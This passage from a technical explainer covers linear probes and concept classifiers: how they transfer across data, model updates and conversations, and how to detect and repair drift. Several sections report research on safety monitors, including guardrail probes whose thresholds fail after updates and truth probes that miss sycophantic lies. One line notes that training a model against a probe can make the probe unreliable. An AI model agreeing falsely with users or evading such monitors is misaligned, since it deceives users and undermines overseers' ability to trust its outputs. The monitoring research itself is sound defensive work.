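A model can also contain a concept that it barely uses. Fel and colleagues trained the whole Waterbirds network, including the part that produces the embeddings. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6% without a penalty, and 86 to 94% with penalties on the background direction at an intermediate layer, depending on the form of the penalty. The original background direction still detected the background at that layer with an AUROC of at least 0.98, even though the network had largely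 stopped relying on the background.

A probe can detect a concept in a language model's activations without that concept affecting the next word. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads a report quoting a toxic message and continues the report with a harmless word such as "removed". A probe can still detect the toxicity in the activations.

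Palit and colleagues traced which of a model's internal features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the model's choice of next word. They then switched off the features that contributed to only one of the two. In Gemma 2 2B, switching off the features specific to the toxicity probe lowered the average toxicity score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next word. Switching off those specific to the next word changed that word every time but lowered the average score only to 102.

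The separation was less clear for truthfulness. Switching off the probe's own features lowered the truthfulness score from 42 to 30 and changed the next word in 25% of cases. In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, switching them off had almost no effect on the score.

Palit and colleagues conclude that the parts of a model that represent a concept are separable from the parts that produce output, but their figures support a weaker claim, because many features contributed to both. Switching off these shared features lowered Gemma's toxicity score by 66 points, slightly more than switching off the probe's own features did, and changed the next word in 38% of cases. Checking only the next word is also a narrow test, since toxicity could influence what the model writes later. The experiment shows that part of what a probe detects has no effect on the next word, but not that the model ignores the concept.

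### When the filter is the right choice

Ridge regression can still be a good detector. Haufe and colleagues contrast the surgeon with a paralysed patient who communicates through a brain-computer interface. The patient needs the signal decoded accurately, and it doesn't matter if some of the weights fall on sensors that only help to cancel the heartbeat. Someone searching for complaints also needs accurate detection, and Sadeghi and Becker's best ridge directions detected concepts clearly better than the mean difference did.

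A large ridge weight doesn't show that its coordinate encodes the concept. Two ridge vectors can also detect the same concept despite having a low cosine, because the same pattern gives different filters when the surrounding variation differs. This could be another reason vectors for one concept sometimes disagree between datasets. Comparing the mean differences instead avoids this problem.

Cancelling noise also works only while the noise keeps the same structure. In the example where the filter is (1, 2), if the variation is bell-shaped, the filter has an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.98 for the first number alone. If the two numbers stopped being correlated within each class and nothing else changed, the filter's AUROC would fall to 0.95, while the first number's would stay at 0.98.

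## When does a concept classifier work on new kinds of data?

A classifier fitted to detect complaints in a shop's emails keeps working on chat messages, hotel reviews or phone transcripts, embedded with the same model, if three conditions hold. First, the concept must move the new embeddings in roughly the same direction as it moved the old ones. Second, the variation unrelated to the concept must be similar, because ridge regression sets the weights to discount the variation in the old examples. Third, the cut-off must fall between the new scores of the two classes.

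The first two conditions determine how well the classifier ranks new items. Let δ be the difference between the class averages in the new data, and Σ_W the within-class covariance there. The gap between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the spread within a class, is

s = w·δ / √(wᵀΣ_W w)

As before, AUROC is Φ(s/√2) if the scores follow bell curves. The third condition affects only the yes-or-no answers.

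The eight-point classifier at λ = 1 shows each of the three failures separately. In the old data, δ is (0, 1), as assumed earlier, and half the items are positive.

| Change in the new data | AUROC | Accuracy at the old cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 87% |
| δ turns from (0, 1) to (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.79 | 71% |
| The spread along the first axis triples | 0.84 | 76% |
| Every item's first number rises by 5 | 0.94 | 71% |

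In the last row, the classifier ranks items as well as before, but 58% of the negatives now score above zero. A user can fix this without labels by moving the threshold so that the same share of items passes as before, provided that the concept is about as common in the new data. When the spread changes, combining the covariance of unlabelled new items with the old mean difference, as described earlier, raises AUROC above 0.95 for λ near zero. The user needs new labels only if the concept's own direction changes.

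### Squares and circles in two colours

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) work out how much worse a classifier performs when the direction changes. They use pictures of squares and circles, each either red or blue, and fit a shape classifier on the red pictures and test it on the blue ones.

Let u_red be the average embedding of the red squares minus that of the red circles, let u_blue be the same difference for blue, and let α be the cosine between the two. The classifier is the mean difference u_red, scaled to length 1. Only the part of u_blue that lies along the classifier separates the blue scores, so the gap between their class averages is α‖u_blue‖. With the cut-off halfway between those averages, each class lies half the gap away from it. If the blue scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ within each class, then

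error = Φ(−α‖u_blue‖ / 2σ)

Suppose ‖u_blue‖ is 4σ. The error is 2% when the two directions coincide, 16% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0. At α = −0.5 it is 84%, because the classifier labels most squares as circles.

The formula assumes that the cut-off is in the middle of the blue classes, and putting it there requires blue labels. The formula therefore measures only the harm done by the direction. The same steps work for a ridge vector w of length 1, with w·u_blue in place of α‖u_blue‖. If blue pictures vary in the same way as red ones, ridge regression may do better than the mean difference because it reduces σ.

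Colour alone doesn't turn the shape direction. Each of the four class averages is an overall average plus three shifts: +p for squares or −p for circles, +q for red or −q for blue, and an interaction, which is +r for red squares and blue circles and −r for the other two. Subtracting circles from squares cancels q and leaves u_red = 2(p + r) and u_blue = 2(p − r). If p and r are perpendicular,

α = (‖p‖² − ‖r‖²) / (‖p‖² + ‖r‖²)

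An interaction half as long as the shape shift gives α = 0.6, and one of equal length gives 0.

This decomposition also shows why mixed examples help. With equal numbers of red and blue pictures, the interaction cancels and the mean difference is 2p. Its cosine with each colour's own direction is √((1 + α)/2). When α is 0, this cosine is 0.71, and the error falls from 50% to 8% if σ stays the same. A shared direction can therefore exist even when a classifier fitted in either context is useless in the other.

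In a network that Yang and colleagues trained on synthetic data, the measured error closely matched the formula. In small image networks, α was higher in deeper layers, so the choice of layer can affect how well a classifier transfers, even when every layer separates the original examples well.

### Why the cosine between two classifiers misleads

Fitting a second classifier on the new data and taking the cosine between the two weight vectors gives a rough prediction of how well the first classifier will transfer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) uses this cosine to compare probes for correct answers. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that its correlation with how well a probe worked on another task was only 0.59.

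Two classifiers can have very different weights in directions along which the data hardly vary, with little effect on their scores. For example, suppose the weights are u = (1, 3) and v = (1, −3), and the new data have a variance of 4 on the first axis and 0.01 on the second. Both scores depend almost entirely on the first coordinate, which both classifiers weight equally, so the scores are similar even though the cosine between u and v is −0.8.

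A better measure weights the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the new data:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv))

In the example, the weighted cosine is (4 − 0.09)/(4 + 0.09) = 0.96. It is the correlation between the two classifiers' scores on the new data, because uᵀΣv is the covariance of those scores.

Ying and colleagues, whose formula for AUROC this section uses, tested both cosines on logistic probes for three language models. They used 24 datasets in three groups, covering truthfulness, gender, and general tasks such as sentiment and topic. For each pair of datasets in the same group, they fitted a probe on each and measured the first probe's AUROC on held-out items from the second dataset. They then fitted a straight line predicting AUROC from each cosine. For the weighted cosine, R², the share of the variation in AUROC that the line accounts for, was above 0.93 in every condition.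 For the ordinary cosine, it ranged from 0.06 on the general tasks to 0.72 on gender.

They also explain why the relation is nearly a straight line. Let z be the highest signal-to-noise ratio s that any direction reaches on the new data, which is the ratio of the Fisher discriminant. The weighted cosine between a classifier and the Fisher discriminant is

cos_Σ = (s/z) √[(1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4)]

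and it approaches s/√(4 + s²) when z is large. As s grows, both this expression and AUROC level off, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line with a slope of 1/√π, or 0.56.

| Signal-to-noise ratio s | Weighted cosine (large z) | AUROC | Straight line, 0.5 + 0.56 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
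| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

For large z and equal-sized classes, s/√(4 + s²) is also the correlation between a classifier's scores and the true labels. The law then means that a classifier ranks new items well if its scores correlate with their labels, which makes the high R² less surprising. Fitting the second probe also requires labelled new data, which could be used to measure AUROC directly. The result is therefore more useful for explaining why the ordinary cosine fails than for predicting transfer.

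The law fits less well in several cases. When Ying and colleagues used mean-difference probes, R² fell from 0.98 to 0.79, because the derivation requires a second probe close to the Fisher discriminant. Ridge regression meets this requirement only when the penalty is light. Weighting by the within-class instead of the total covariance lowered R² to 0.83. In simulations, R² was 0.67 when the classes overlapped heavily and 0.84 when some datasets had very unequal classes.

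The eight-point example shows the effect of overlap. Its z is only 2.4, and the ridge classifier's AUROC of 0.94 corresponds to a weighted cosine of 0.96. If z were large, the same AUROC would correspond to a weighted cosine of 0.74. Ying and colleagues estimated z at more than 20 on every dataset, but they probably overestimated the real separation because they had fewer examples than dimensions.

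Standardising each coordinate does not work as well as using the full covariance. It uses only the variance of each coordinate, and R² ranged from 0.002 to 0.72, about as poor as with ordinary cosine similarity.

### Ridge directions on a map

*Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (Rahman, Barrett and Last, 2026) shows how hard low cosines are to interpret. AlphaEarth, Google's satellite embedding model, describes each place on land by 64 numbers. Rahman, Barrett and Last fitted ridge regressions that predict measurements such as rainfall and elevation from these numbers. One set of fits covered the continental United States. Another used only the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 500 places, with each group of neighbours covering an area roughly 25 to 50 kilometres across.

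The national fits were accurate, with R² between 0.84 for rainfall and 0.98 for elevation. The local fits for rainfall had a median R² of 0.93, partly because rainfall varies little over such distances. Yet the local and national weight vectors had a cosine of only 0.14 for rainfall, 0.21 for temperature, 0.28 for a vegetation index and 0.36 for elevation. Random directions would have a cosine of about 0.10.

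Rahman and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that the embeddings lie on a curved surface, so the direction of "more rain" changes from place to place. The second is that the conditions that accompany rainfall differ between mountains and plains, so a local fit picks up relationships that may not hold elsewhere.

The cosines can't distinguish between the two, and they don't show that the directions fail to transfer. Regions with different covariances get different ridge vectors even if rainfall moves the embedding the same way everywhere. Fitting 64 weights to 100 examples also adds noise. The high national R² shows that one direction can work reasonably well across the whole country, although much of that accuracy may come from telling regions apart. In earlier work on the same embeddings, Rahman found that withholding whole blocks of territory from fitting lowered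 R² by only 0.017 on average, though that work included non-linear models. Scoring each region with another region's ridge vector would test transfer more directly.

The researchers also tried to make a place "wetter" by adding the rainfall direction to its embedding and looking up the nearest real place. Across the measurements they tested, a step of one standard deviation along the ridge directions changed the target by 0.007 standard deviations, compared with 0.073 for a step along a local principal component. They attribute the smaller change to curvature. Another possible explanation is that ridge regression fits a vector to predict the target from an embedding, not to describe how embeddings change with the target.

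### Truth probes under negation

Researchers have tested transfer extensively with truth probes, which use a language model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) fitted logistic probes at every layer of four models. One training set contained statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and one test set contained negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

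In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the probe was nearly perfect on the original kind of statement from layer 4 onward. But on negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. A simple explanation is that the early layers represent whether the city and the country belong together. If they do, the plain statement is true and its negation is false.

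This is the same problem as in the shape-and-colour example, with truth as the shape and negation as the colour. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance, and the direction that stays the same accounted for about 10%. If the two directions are perpendicular, the formula for α gives roughly −0.6. At layer 12 the shares were equal, so the formula gives 0. In the middle layers, the direction that stays the same accounted for the larger share, and the probe then worked on negated statements too.

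The dependence on layer may explain why other studies disagree about negation. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that negating statements left the AUROC of linear probes unchanged. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that negation and a move to a different collection of texts both broke truth probes in medical question answering, but that a change of register, such as from formal to informal wording, did little harm. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success under negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe.

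### New prompts, harder questions and other kinds of lie

Changing the text around a statement can matter as much as changing the statement itself. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, probes fitted with and without this wrapping were almost perpendicular. A low cosine proves little, but the probes fitted on bare statements also lost much of their AUROC on wrapped ones at some layers. Someone who fits a classifier on activations should therefore use the same template for the examples and the new items. If the template differs between the positive and negative examples, the classifier can learn the template instead of the concept. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a probe with 100% accuracy that had learned only the format of the tasks.

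Truth probes also failed on statements that take more steps to check. A probe fitted on claims about how many of two listed cities are in a country had an AUROC of 0.57 on the same kind of claim about five cities. A probe fitted on the five-city claims reached 0.82, so the activations contained a usable direction that the first probe had missed. But for sums with three operations, even a probe fitted on such sums had an AUROC of only 0.59 with the question added, so more varied examples are unlikely to help a linear classifier much there.

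*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* covers a wider range of data. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes fitted on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four. They failed, with AUROCs of about 0.55, on two kinds of lie. In the first, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the dataset labelled true statements as lies because they broke the user's expectation. A probe for literal truth should fail on the second kind, since those labels don't match literal truth.

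A single probe fitted on all the datasets performed about as well on each as the best separate probe. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues then removed the shared directions from the activations and fitted new probes on each kind of data. Each new probe was still accurate on the kind of data it was fitted on but close to chance on the others. This model therefore represents truth along both shared and specific directions, and a probe fitted on one kind of data mixes them. That data alone isn't enough to tell which part will transfer, so examples from several sources are more useful than the same number from one.

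Closely matched training examples can be too narrow to prepare a classifier for new kinds of data. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, built pairs of programs that differed only in a small bug, such as a plus sign changed to a minus sign. On one benchmark, directions fitted on such pairs distinguished the correct program from the buggy one with high accuracy, but didn't transfer to choosing the correct program among several written by language models. Real failed attempts differ from correct programs by more than one wrong symbol. The directions were mean differences and principal components, but ridge regression would have had the same narrow examples to learn from.

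### From short inputs to long ones

New data also commonly differs in length. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind fitted probes on short examples to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Some test prompts hid an attack among whole collections of computer code, and the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

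Kramár and colleagues' simplest linear probe computes a score w·x for every token and averages the scores. It missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. Averaging dilutes the attack in a long prompt. For example, if 1,000 tokens average 3 and the other 900,000 average −1, the overall average is −0.996, almost the same as a harmless prompt's −1. The strict cut-off also contributed to the 99% miss rate. They set it on short inputs and weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

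Taking the highest value of a moving average over the tokens avoids the dilution. A linear probe used this way missed 2% of long attacks, but it wrongly flagged 14% of harmless long prompts, up from 0.5%. A longer text has more chances of a high score by accident, so a cut-off chosen on short texts is too low for long ones. If token scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of a million about 4.9.

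Kramár and colleagues selected a nonlinear probe that learns which tokens to weight and takes the highest weighted average over windows of ten tokens. Fitted only on short examples, it missed 3% of long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. A related probe fitted on long examples gave similar results but was 22 times as expensive to train.

A user can apply a ridge classifier to a long document by cutting it into pieces about as long as the training examples and taking the highest score. The cut-off for that score should then be set using long documents that lack the concept. Transfer from long texts to short ones may be easier. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* cites work by Obeso and colleagues in which probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, but not the reverse.

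### Concepts that form several clusters

Some concepts have no single direction even in the original data. Suppose the concept is "abnormal temperature" and one axis of the embedding represents temperature. Fevers lie at one end, dangerously low temperatures at the other, and normal readings in between. If the two abnormal groups are equally large and equally far from normal, the difference Δμ between the abnormal and normal means is zero. The ridge vector is a multiple of (S_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ, so it is also zero, and every item gets the same score.

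The same happens with the coloured shapes if the positives are red squares and blue circles. The shape and colour shifts cancel within each class, so the class means differ by 2r. A linear classifier can separate these classes only if there is an interaction r, the same component that harms the transfer of a shape classifier.

Positive clusters that lie in different directions from the negatives are less of a problem, but they still weaken the classifier. Suppose the negatives centre on the origin, and the positives form k equally large clusters, each 4 standard deviations out along its own axis. By symmetry, ridge regression gives the k axes equal weight, so each cluster's average score is only 4/√k standard deviations above the negatives' average. AUROC falls from 0.998 with one cluster to 0.92 with four and 0.76 with sixteen.

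A new cluster causes a worse failure. The examples might include complaints about deliveries and staff but none about billing. If billing complaints lie along an axis of their own, they get the same average score as the negatives, and adding more complaints about deliveries wouldn't change this.

If the user can tell the clusters apart, fitting a separate classifier for each and taking the highest score works better. With sixteen clusters and exactly known directions, this raises AUROC from 0.76 to about 0.98. This method needs enough examples of every cluster, and the cut-off has to rise with the number of classifiers for the same reason it has to rise with the length of a text.

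## What happens when the embedding model or its context changes?

A concept vector is fitted to one model's embeddings. When a developer retrains or replaces the model, every item gets a new embedding, and the stored weights may no longer work. The right fix depends on whether the scores have all shifted together, the concept is now encoded along different axes, or no weighted sum of the new embedding's coordinates can recover it.

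In the eight-point example, the classifier at λ = 1 gives item A a score of 0.19 and item B a score of −0.08. Suppose an update lowers the second number of every embedding by 0.5. The classifier's weight on that number is 0.944, so every score falls by 0.944 × 0.5 = 0.47. A now scores −0.28 and B scores −0.56. A still ranks above B, but the classifier now classifies both as negative. Lowering the cut-off by 0.47 restores the old decisions.

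Now suppose the new model produces the same two numbers in the opposite order. A becomes (2, −1) and scores −2.31, while B becomes (1, 5) and scores 3.25. The old weights now apply mostly to the irrelevant number, so no cut-off helps. Refitting on the same eight examples fixes this, because ridge regression makes the same predictions whichever order the numbers are in. But if the new model gives both classes the same average embedding, refitting fails too.

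| Change in the new embeddings | AUROC, old classifier | Accuracy at the old cut-off | AUROC after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 87% | 0.94 |
| Every second number falls by 0.5 | 0.94 | 74% | 0.94 |
| The two numbers trade places | 0.52 | 51% | 0.94 |
| The second number no longer differs between the classes | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |

### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

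Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the threshold problem in real language models. They fitted linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then applied the same probes and thresholds to 16 publicly released updates of the models. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 comparisons.

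The share of harmless prompts that were flagged at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. But AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. If the harmless scores are normally distributed, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, and raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations would put about 15% of them above it.

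Eight of the ten increases came from the first nine comparisons. The other nine comparisons differed in both the kind of update and the prompt format, so the study can't show which updates are riskier.

The repair needs no new labels. Shire and Kim scored the stored harmless prompts with the updated model and moved the threshold so that 1% of them scored above it. In the first nine comparisons, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. They also describe a similar study in which resetting the threshold worked only if the harmless prompts came from the same population as those used to validate the old threshold. Someone with a complaint classifier should therefore store ordinary customer messages rather than just any harmless text.

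### Why a stored vector doesn't fit a new model

Embedding models often differ in their number of dimensions. MiniLM gives 384 numbers per text and bge-base gives 768, so the dot product between one model's concept vector and the other's embeddings is undefined. Even when the dimensions match, a concept vector is unlikely to transfer, because each model starts training from random weights and the fifth number in one model need not correspond to the fifth number in the other. Models trained on cosines of unit-length vectors can still differ by a rotation, since rotating all the vectors leaves their cosines unchanged.

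Continuing training from the old weights usually disrupts a classifier less than training a new model, because the axes start out the same. Even so, probes in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training.

### Carrying the weights across

Let x be an item's old embedding and z its new one, and suppose that x ≈ Mz + c for some matrix M and vector c. Substituting Mz + c for x in the old score gives the new weight vector Mᵀw, as in the earlier transfer between language models, and adds w·c to the intercept. If the second number in every embedding falls by 0.5, M is the identity matrix and c is (0, 0.5), which raises the intercept from −1.583 to −1.111. If the two numbers in every embedding are swapped, M swaps them back, and Mᵀw is (0.944, 0.111).

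The user can again fit M and c by ridge regression, on a few thousand unlabelled items embedded with both models. If X and Z hold the centred old and new embeddings, one item per row, then

Mᵀ = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ZᵀX, and c = x̄ − Mz̄

Multiplying the first formula by w reveals a shortcut:

Mᵀw = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹Zᵀ(Xw)

Xw is the list of old scores, apart from a constant, so the carried vector is the same one a ridge regression would find if it predicted the old scores from the new embeddings. A user with one concept can therefore skip M and fit that regression directly, which requires only the unlabelled items and their old scores, saved before the old model is retired.

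Detectors that Sadeghi and Becker transferred between unrelated language models kept 81–91% of their above-chance AUROC. Transfer can work better between versions of the same model. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* fitted a map on unlabelled activations from both versions, and this fully restored the probes in all nine cases tested. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the loss, so the space had stretched as well as rotated.

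The threshold should be checked separately after such a repair. Shire and Kim also fitted ridge maps between model versions. The mapped probes ranked prompts well, but their false-alarm rate was too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. With the best pure rotation instead of a ridge map, this happened in 13 of the 27. One likely reason is that regression predictions vary less than the values they predict. If a map accounts for 75% of the variance in the old harmless scores, the mapped scores have only 87% of the old standard deviation, and a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless items flags about 0.4%.

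Fitting a map for every pair of models becomes tedious when there are many, so *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) maps each model into one shared space. Logistic probes fitted in that space on four models had an average AUROC of 0.959 on a fifth model added later, without refitting. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives a theoretical basis for such sharing. Under its assumptions, a concept that two models both represent corresponds to exactly one linear score on a common space, and that score can be translated into weights for either model.

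### Keeping the examples and refitting

Refitting is simpler if the user has kept the labelled examples. Embedding a few dozen texts with the new model takes seconds, and the ridge fit takes less. The refitted classifier can also benefit from a better model, whereas one carried over from the old model at best reproduces the old scores, including their mistakes. Refitting requires the original texts, so it is worth storing them with their labels, and not only their embeddings or the fitted vector.

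Carrying the weights over makes sense when the examples are gone or the old classifier was fitted on many more labels than the user can still access. It also keeps scores comparable over time, which matters when tracking the number of complaints from month to month.

Refitting recovers only what the new embeddings still contain. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a language model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for a probe frozen at the start and to 0.792 for a probe refitted at each stage, so refitting avoided about half of the loss. The remaining drop suggests that the information became harder to read linearly, though the experiment doesn't separate lost information from other changes in the geometry.

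### Evidence from search engines

Companies that run embedding-based search face the same problem on a larger scale, because a new model makes millions of stored embeddings obsolete. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) maps each new query into the old space, using the same M and c as the repair above. With 20,000 pairs of old and new embeddings, a rotation found 95 to 97% of the text items that a full re-embedding would have found, and a small neural network found 98 to 99%. When the old model was GloVe, a much older method based on word vectors, these figures fell to 59% and 72%.

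Some of these results are hard to explain. Queries embedded with the new model, MPNet, still found 59 to 72% of the right items among MiniLM embeddings without any map between the two models' embeddings, even though the models have different numbers of dimensions and no common axes.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, had much less success with such maps. They tested five kinds on 15 pairs of models and counted how many of the documents people had judged relevant appeared in the top ten. For the upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base, a rotation reached 47% of the new model's result and a ridge map 64%. The old model alone reached 95%, so mapping the queries was far worse than not upgrading. A map beat the old model for only one of the 15 pairs, by at most 0.0044, and both models in that pair were from the Qwen3-Embedding family.

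Zhao and colleagues object that earlier work compared maps only with the new model. A carried-over concept classifier should likewise be compared with the old classifier on the old embeddings, since people can often keep using the old model. Neither study tested classification, and poor search results don't imply that concept classifiers will carry over poorly. The map must preserve fine distinctions in every direction for search to work well, but it only has to preserve a classifier's scores for the classifier to carry over.

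### From base models to distilled ones

Developers often turn a base language model into a reasoning model by distillation, which means training it on text written by a stronger model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tests whether probes still work afterwards. For each of four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Tsatsos fitted a ridge logistic probe to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that contain the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" He then applied the probe unchanged to a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and to the developer's own chat model, always testing on types of prompt the probe had not seen.

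| Successor | Rotation of the mean difference | Change in the old probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled models | 31° to 35° | −0.011 to +0.010 |
| Chat models | 17° to 34° | −0.006 to +0.027 |

The probes started at AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.93 and lost almost nothing. But with only 450 prompts, the intervals include a loss of up to about 0.045 in one distilled model. On a separate set of 1,974 prompts about sensitive topics, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

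A 30° turn of the mean difference would leave 87% of the separation between the classes, by the cosine rule from the coloured shapes example. The probes kept 88 to 98% in the distilled models, somewhat more than expected from their angles, possibly because part of the turn was towards directions that don't affect the probes' scores. These estimates are rough. Tsatsos also found that directions unrelated to safety, such as one for prompt length, turned by similar amounts.

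The threshold worked less well than the ranking. In the base models, probes with the default cut-off of zero flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, and in the distilled models they flagged 38 to 68%. All the distilled models came from one training recipe, so other recipes could change the ranking more.

### When fine-tuning changes what the model represents

In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) report a case where frozen probes did get worse. They fitted logistic probes for truth on 1,600 plain statements, then fine-tuned the language models on about 40,000 invented documents per model, describing a fictional AI company and its assistant. They used the frozen probes to score statements about whether certain people, places and companies exist, and measured how well the scores separated real ones from fictional and made-up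 ones.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned directly | Fine-tuned by grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Grafting means training an earlier version of the model on the documents, then adding the resulting change in weights to the finished model. The figures are AUROCs averaged over four fine-tuned models.

The probe's score in Qwen may have fallen partly because the model's own representation of what is true changed. On the plain statements used to fit it, the probe still had an AUROC of 0.97 or more in the directly fine-tuned models. Under three other prompt formats, it averaged 0.87 to 0.90, down from 0.97 to 0.98 in the original model. But the fine-tuned models had also begun to answer that invented things were real. After direct fine-tuning, Qwen gave Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance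 of being real, up from 3%. A probe that correctly read the model's altered representation would also score worse against the facts.

Further training can reverse the decline. After a second stage of training on chat transcripts, the frozen probe's AUROC in Qwen rose to 0.91, above its value in the original model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that training a model against a probe can also make the probe unreliable.

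### Change within a conversation

A language model's activations depend on everything earlier in its input, so a concept vector can fail even when the weights stay the same. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues fitted logistic probes that separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B. They then placed the questions after long conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it made claims about the spiritual power of chakras.

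The probe still mostly scored the factual answer higher on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but it scored false answers as more factual than true ones on questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 78% to zero after that conversation, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

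The cause seems to be the role the model is playing. Conversations written by a different model had the same effect, and when Gemma played both sides of an argument about consciousness, the scores flipped each time the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories on similar themes changed the scores much less. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. The evidence comes from a small number of conversations.

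Varied training examples only partly helped. An early version of the probe reversed the order of its scores when a prompt declared "opposite day" and told the model to give wrong answers. Lampinen and colleagues added examples with that prompt and refitted the probe, but it still reversed after the longer conversations. A test on general questions would have missed this problem, and moving the threshold can't fix it because the scores are in the wrong order.

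Changes in context affect classifiers fitted on a chat model's activations. An embedding model that processes each message separately gives a message the same embedding regardless of what came before it. If the user embeds a message together with the preceding ones, the context can change its score, so the training examples and test items should include similar context.

### Checking for drift

The most informative check is to rescore a small labelled test set, never used for fitting, after every change to the model, prompt template or context length. The set should include near misses and, for activations, items placed late in realistic conversations. Reusing the same items removes much of the sampling noise, since their difficulty stays the same. The user should record AUROC and the detection and false-alarm rates at the current cut-off. When Shire and Kim checked AUROC alone, they flagged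 only 1.9% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved.

The score distribution can reveal threshold problems without labels. Shire and Kim rescored stored harmless prompts, took the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and used these to estimate how many would score above the threshold. This method flagged 92% of the harmful changes and raised no alarm in 90% of the other cases. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which detects any kind of difference between two distributions, caught more of the harmful changes but also raised an alarm in nearly half of the other cases. Many changes in the distribution barely affect the share of items above the threshold, which is what matters.

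Tracking the scores of both stored items and incoming messages helps show why scores change. If the stored items' scores change, the model or its settings must have changed. If only the incoming messages' scores change, the messages are different, perhaps because more of them are complaints.

If the old classifier still measures the concept, its scores should agree with those of a classifier refitted on the re-embedded examples. The user can check this by scoring a few thousand unlabelled items with both classifiers and correlating the scores. If both can run on the new embeddings, this correlation is the covariance-weighted cosine between their weight vectors. The ordinary cosine can wrongly suggest that the old classifier no longer works. In Tsatsos's study, it was only 0.67 to 0.77 between the base model's probe and the probe fitted on the distilled model, although the old probe ranked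 prompts about as well as before.

Two classifiers fitted on different examples disagree somewhat even within one model, so the user needs to know how large that disagreement was before the update. The items on which the old and refitted classifiers differ most are also the best ones to label next. Together with the test set, these comparisons usually point to a repair:

| Result after the change | Probable cause | Repair |
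|---|---|---|
| AUROC is steady, but the share above the cut-off has changed | The scores have shifted or spread | Reset the threshold |
| The old classifier's AUROC has fallen, but the refitted one's hasn't | The space has rotated or stretched | Use the refitted classifier, or carry the old weights across |
| Both AUROCs have fallen | The concept is harder to read linearly | Try another layer or model, or keep the old one |
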